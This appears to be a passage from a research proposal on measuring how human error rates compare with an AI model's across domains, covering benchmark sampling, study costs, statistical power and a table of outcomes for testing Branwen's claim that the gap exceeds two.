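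Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, to show why the sampling of items matters. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it does with larger numbers. They recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the items into types and draw from each, and note that a small, well-designed sample can be more valid than a large one. Their work concerns items within a benchmark, and sampling the domains at random would be a further step.

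A cheaper first study could build on existing tests. Having a second professional do each of the 1,320 GDPval tasks would take about 9,200 hours, and doing the same for the Remote Labor Index would take about 7,000. With blind grading, this would give human error rates for 44 occupations and 23 categories of freelance work. But neither test's domains were chosen at random, so the results would not settle the size of the gap for work outside them.

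### Results that would decide the claim

Branwen claims that the general gap is above two and that the gap on narrow datasets understates it. To test the second claim, the researchers should also give the same groups of people and the same model 20 items from each of 60 widely used benchmarks. At five minutes an item and two people per item, this would add 200 hours. They should include GPT-3, since Branwen's claim was about that model, or an open model of similar age and ability if GPT-3 is no longer available. Testing a current model would show whether his inference still holds.

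A study of 60 domains with 20 tasks each would probably show that the gap exceeds 2 if the true gap were much larger than 2, but not if it were only slightly larger. If the true gap were 3 and τ were 0.8, the study would have about a 90% chance of producing an interval entirely above 2. If the true gap were 2.3, the chance would be about 20%.

The researchers would also need a rule for when the gap varies too much for one number to be useful. The table's threshold of a quarter of domains on each side is arbitrary, so they should fix it before collecting data. They should estimate the share of domains on each side from the fitted model, because random error makes the measured ratios more spread out than the true ones.

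| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The interval for the general gap is entirely above 2, and the general gap is clearly larger than the benchmark gap | Confirms the lower-bound claim |
| The interval is entirely above 2, but the benchmark gap is as large or larger | The general gap is above two, but benchmarks do not understate it |
| The interval is entirely below 2 | Refutes the claim that the general gap is above two |
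| The interval includes 2 | Undecided without more domains |
| At least a quarter of domains have ratios below 1 and at least a quarter have ratios above 2 | No single gap describes the domains, whatever the average is |
| The gap is below 1 for text and above 2 for tasks | No single gap covers both readings of "all domains" |
| The gap is above 2 against one group of people or with one set of weights, and below 2 with another | The claim is true or false only for a stated definition |
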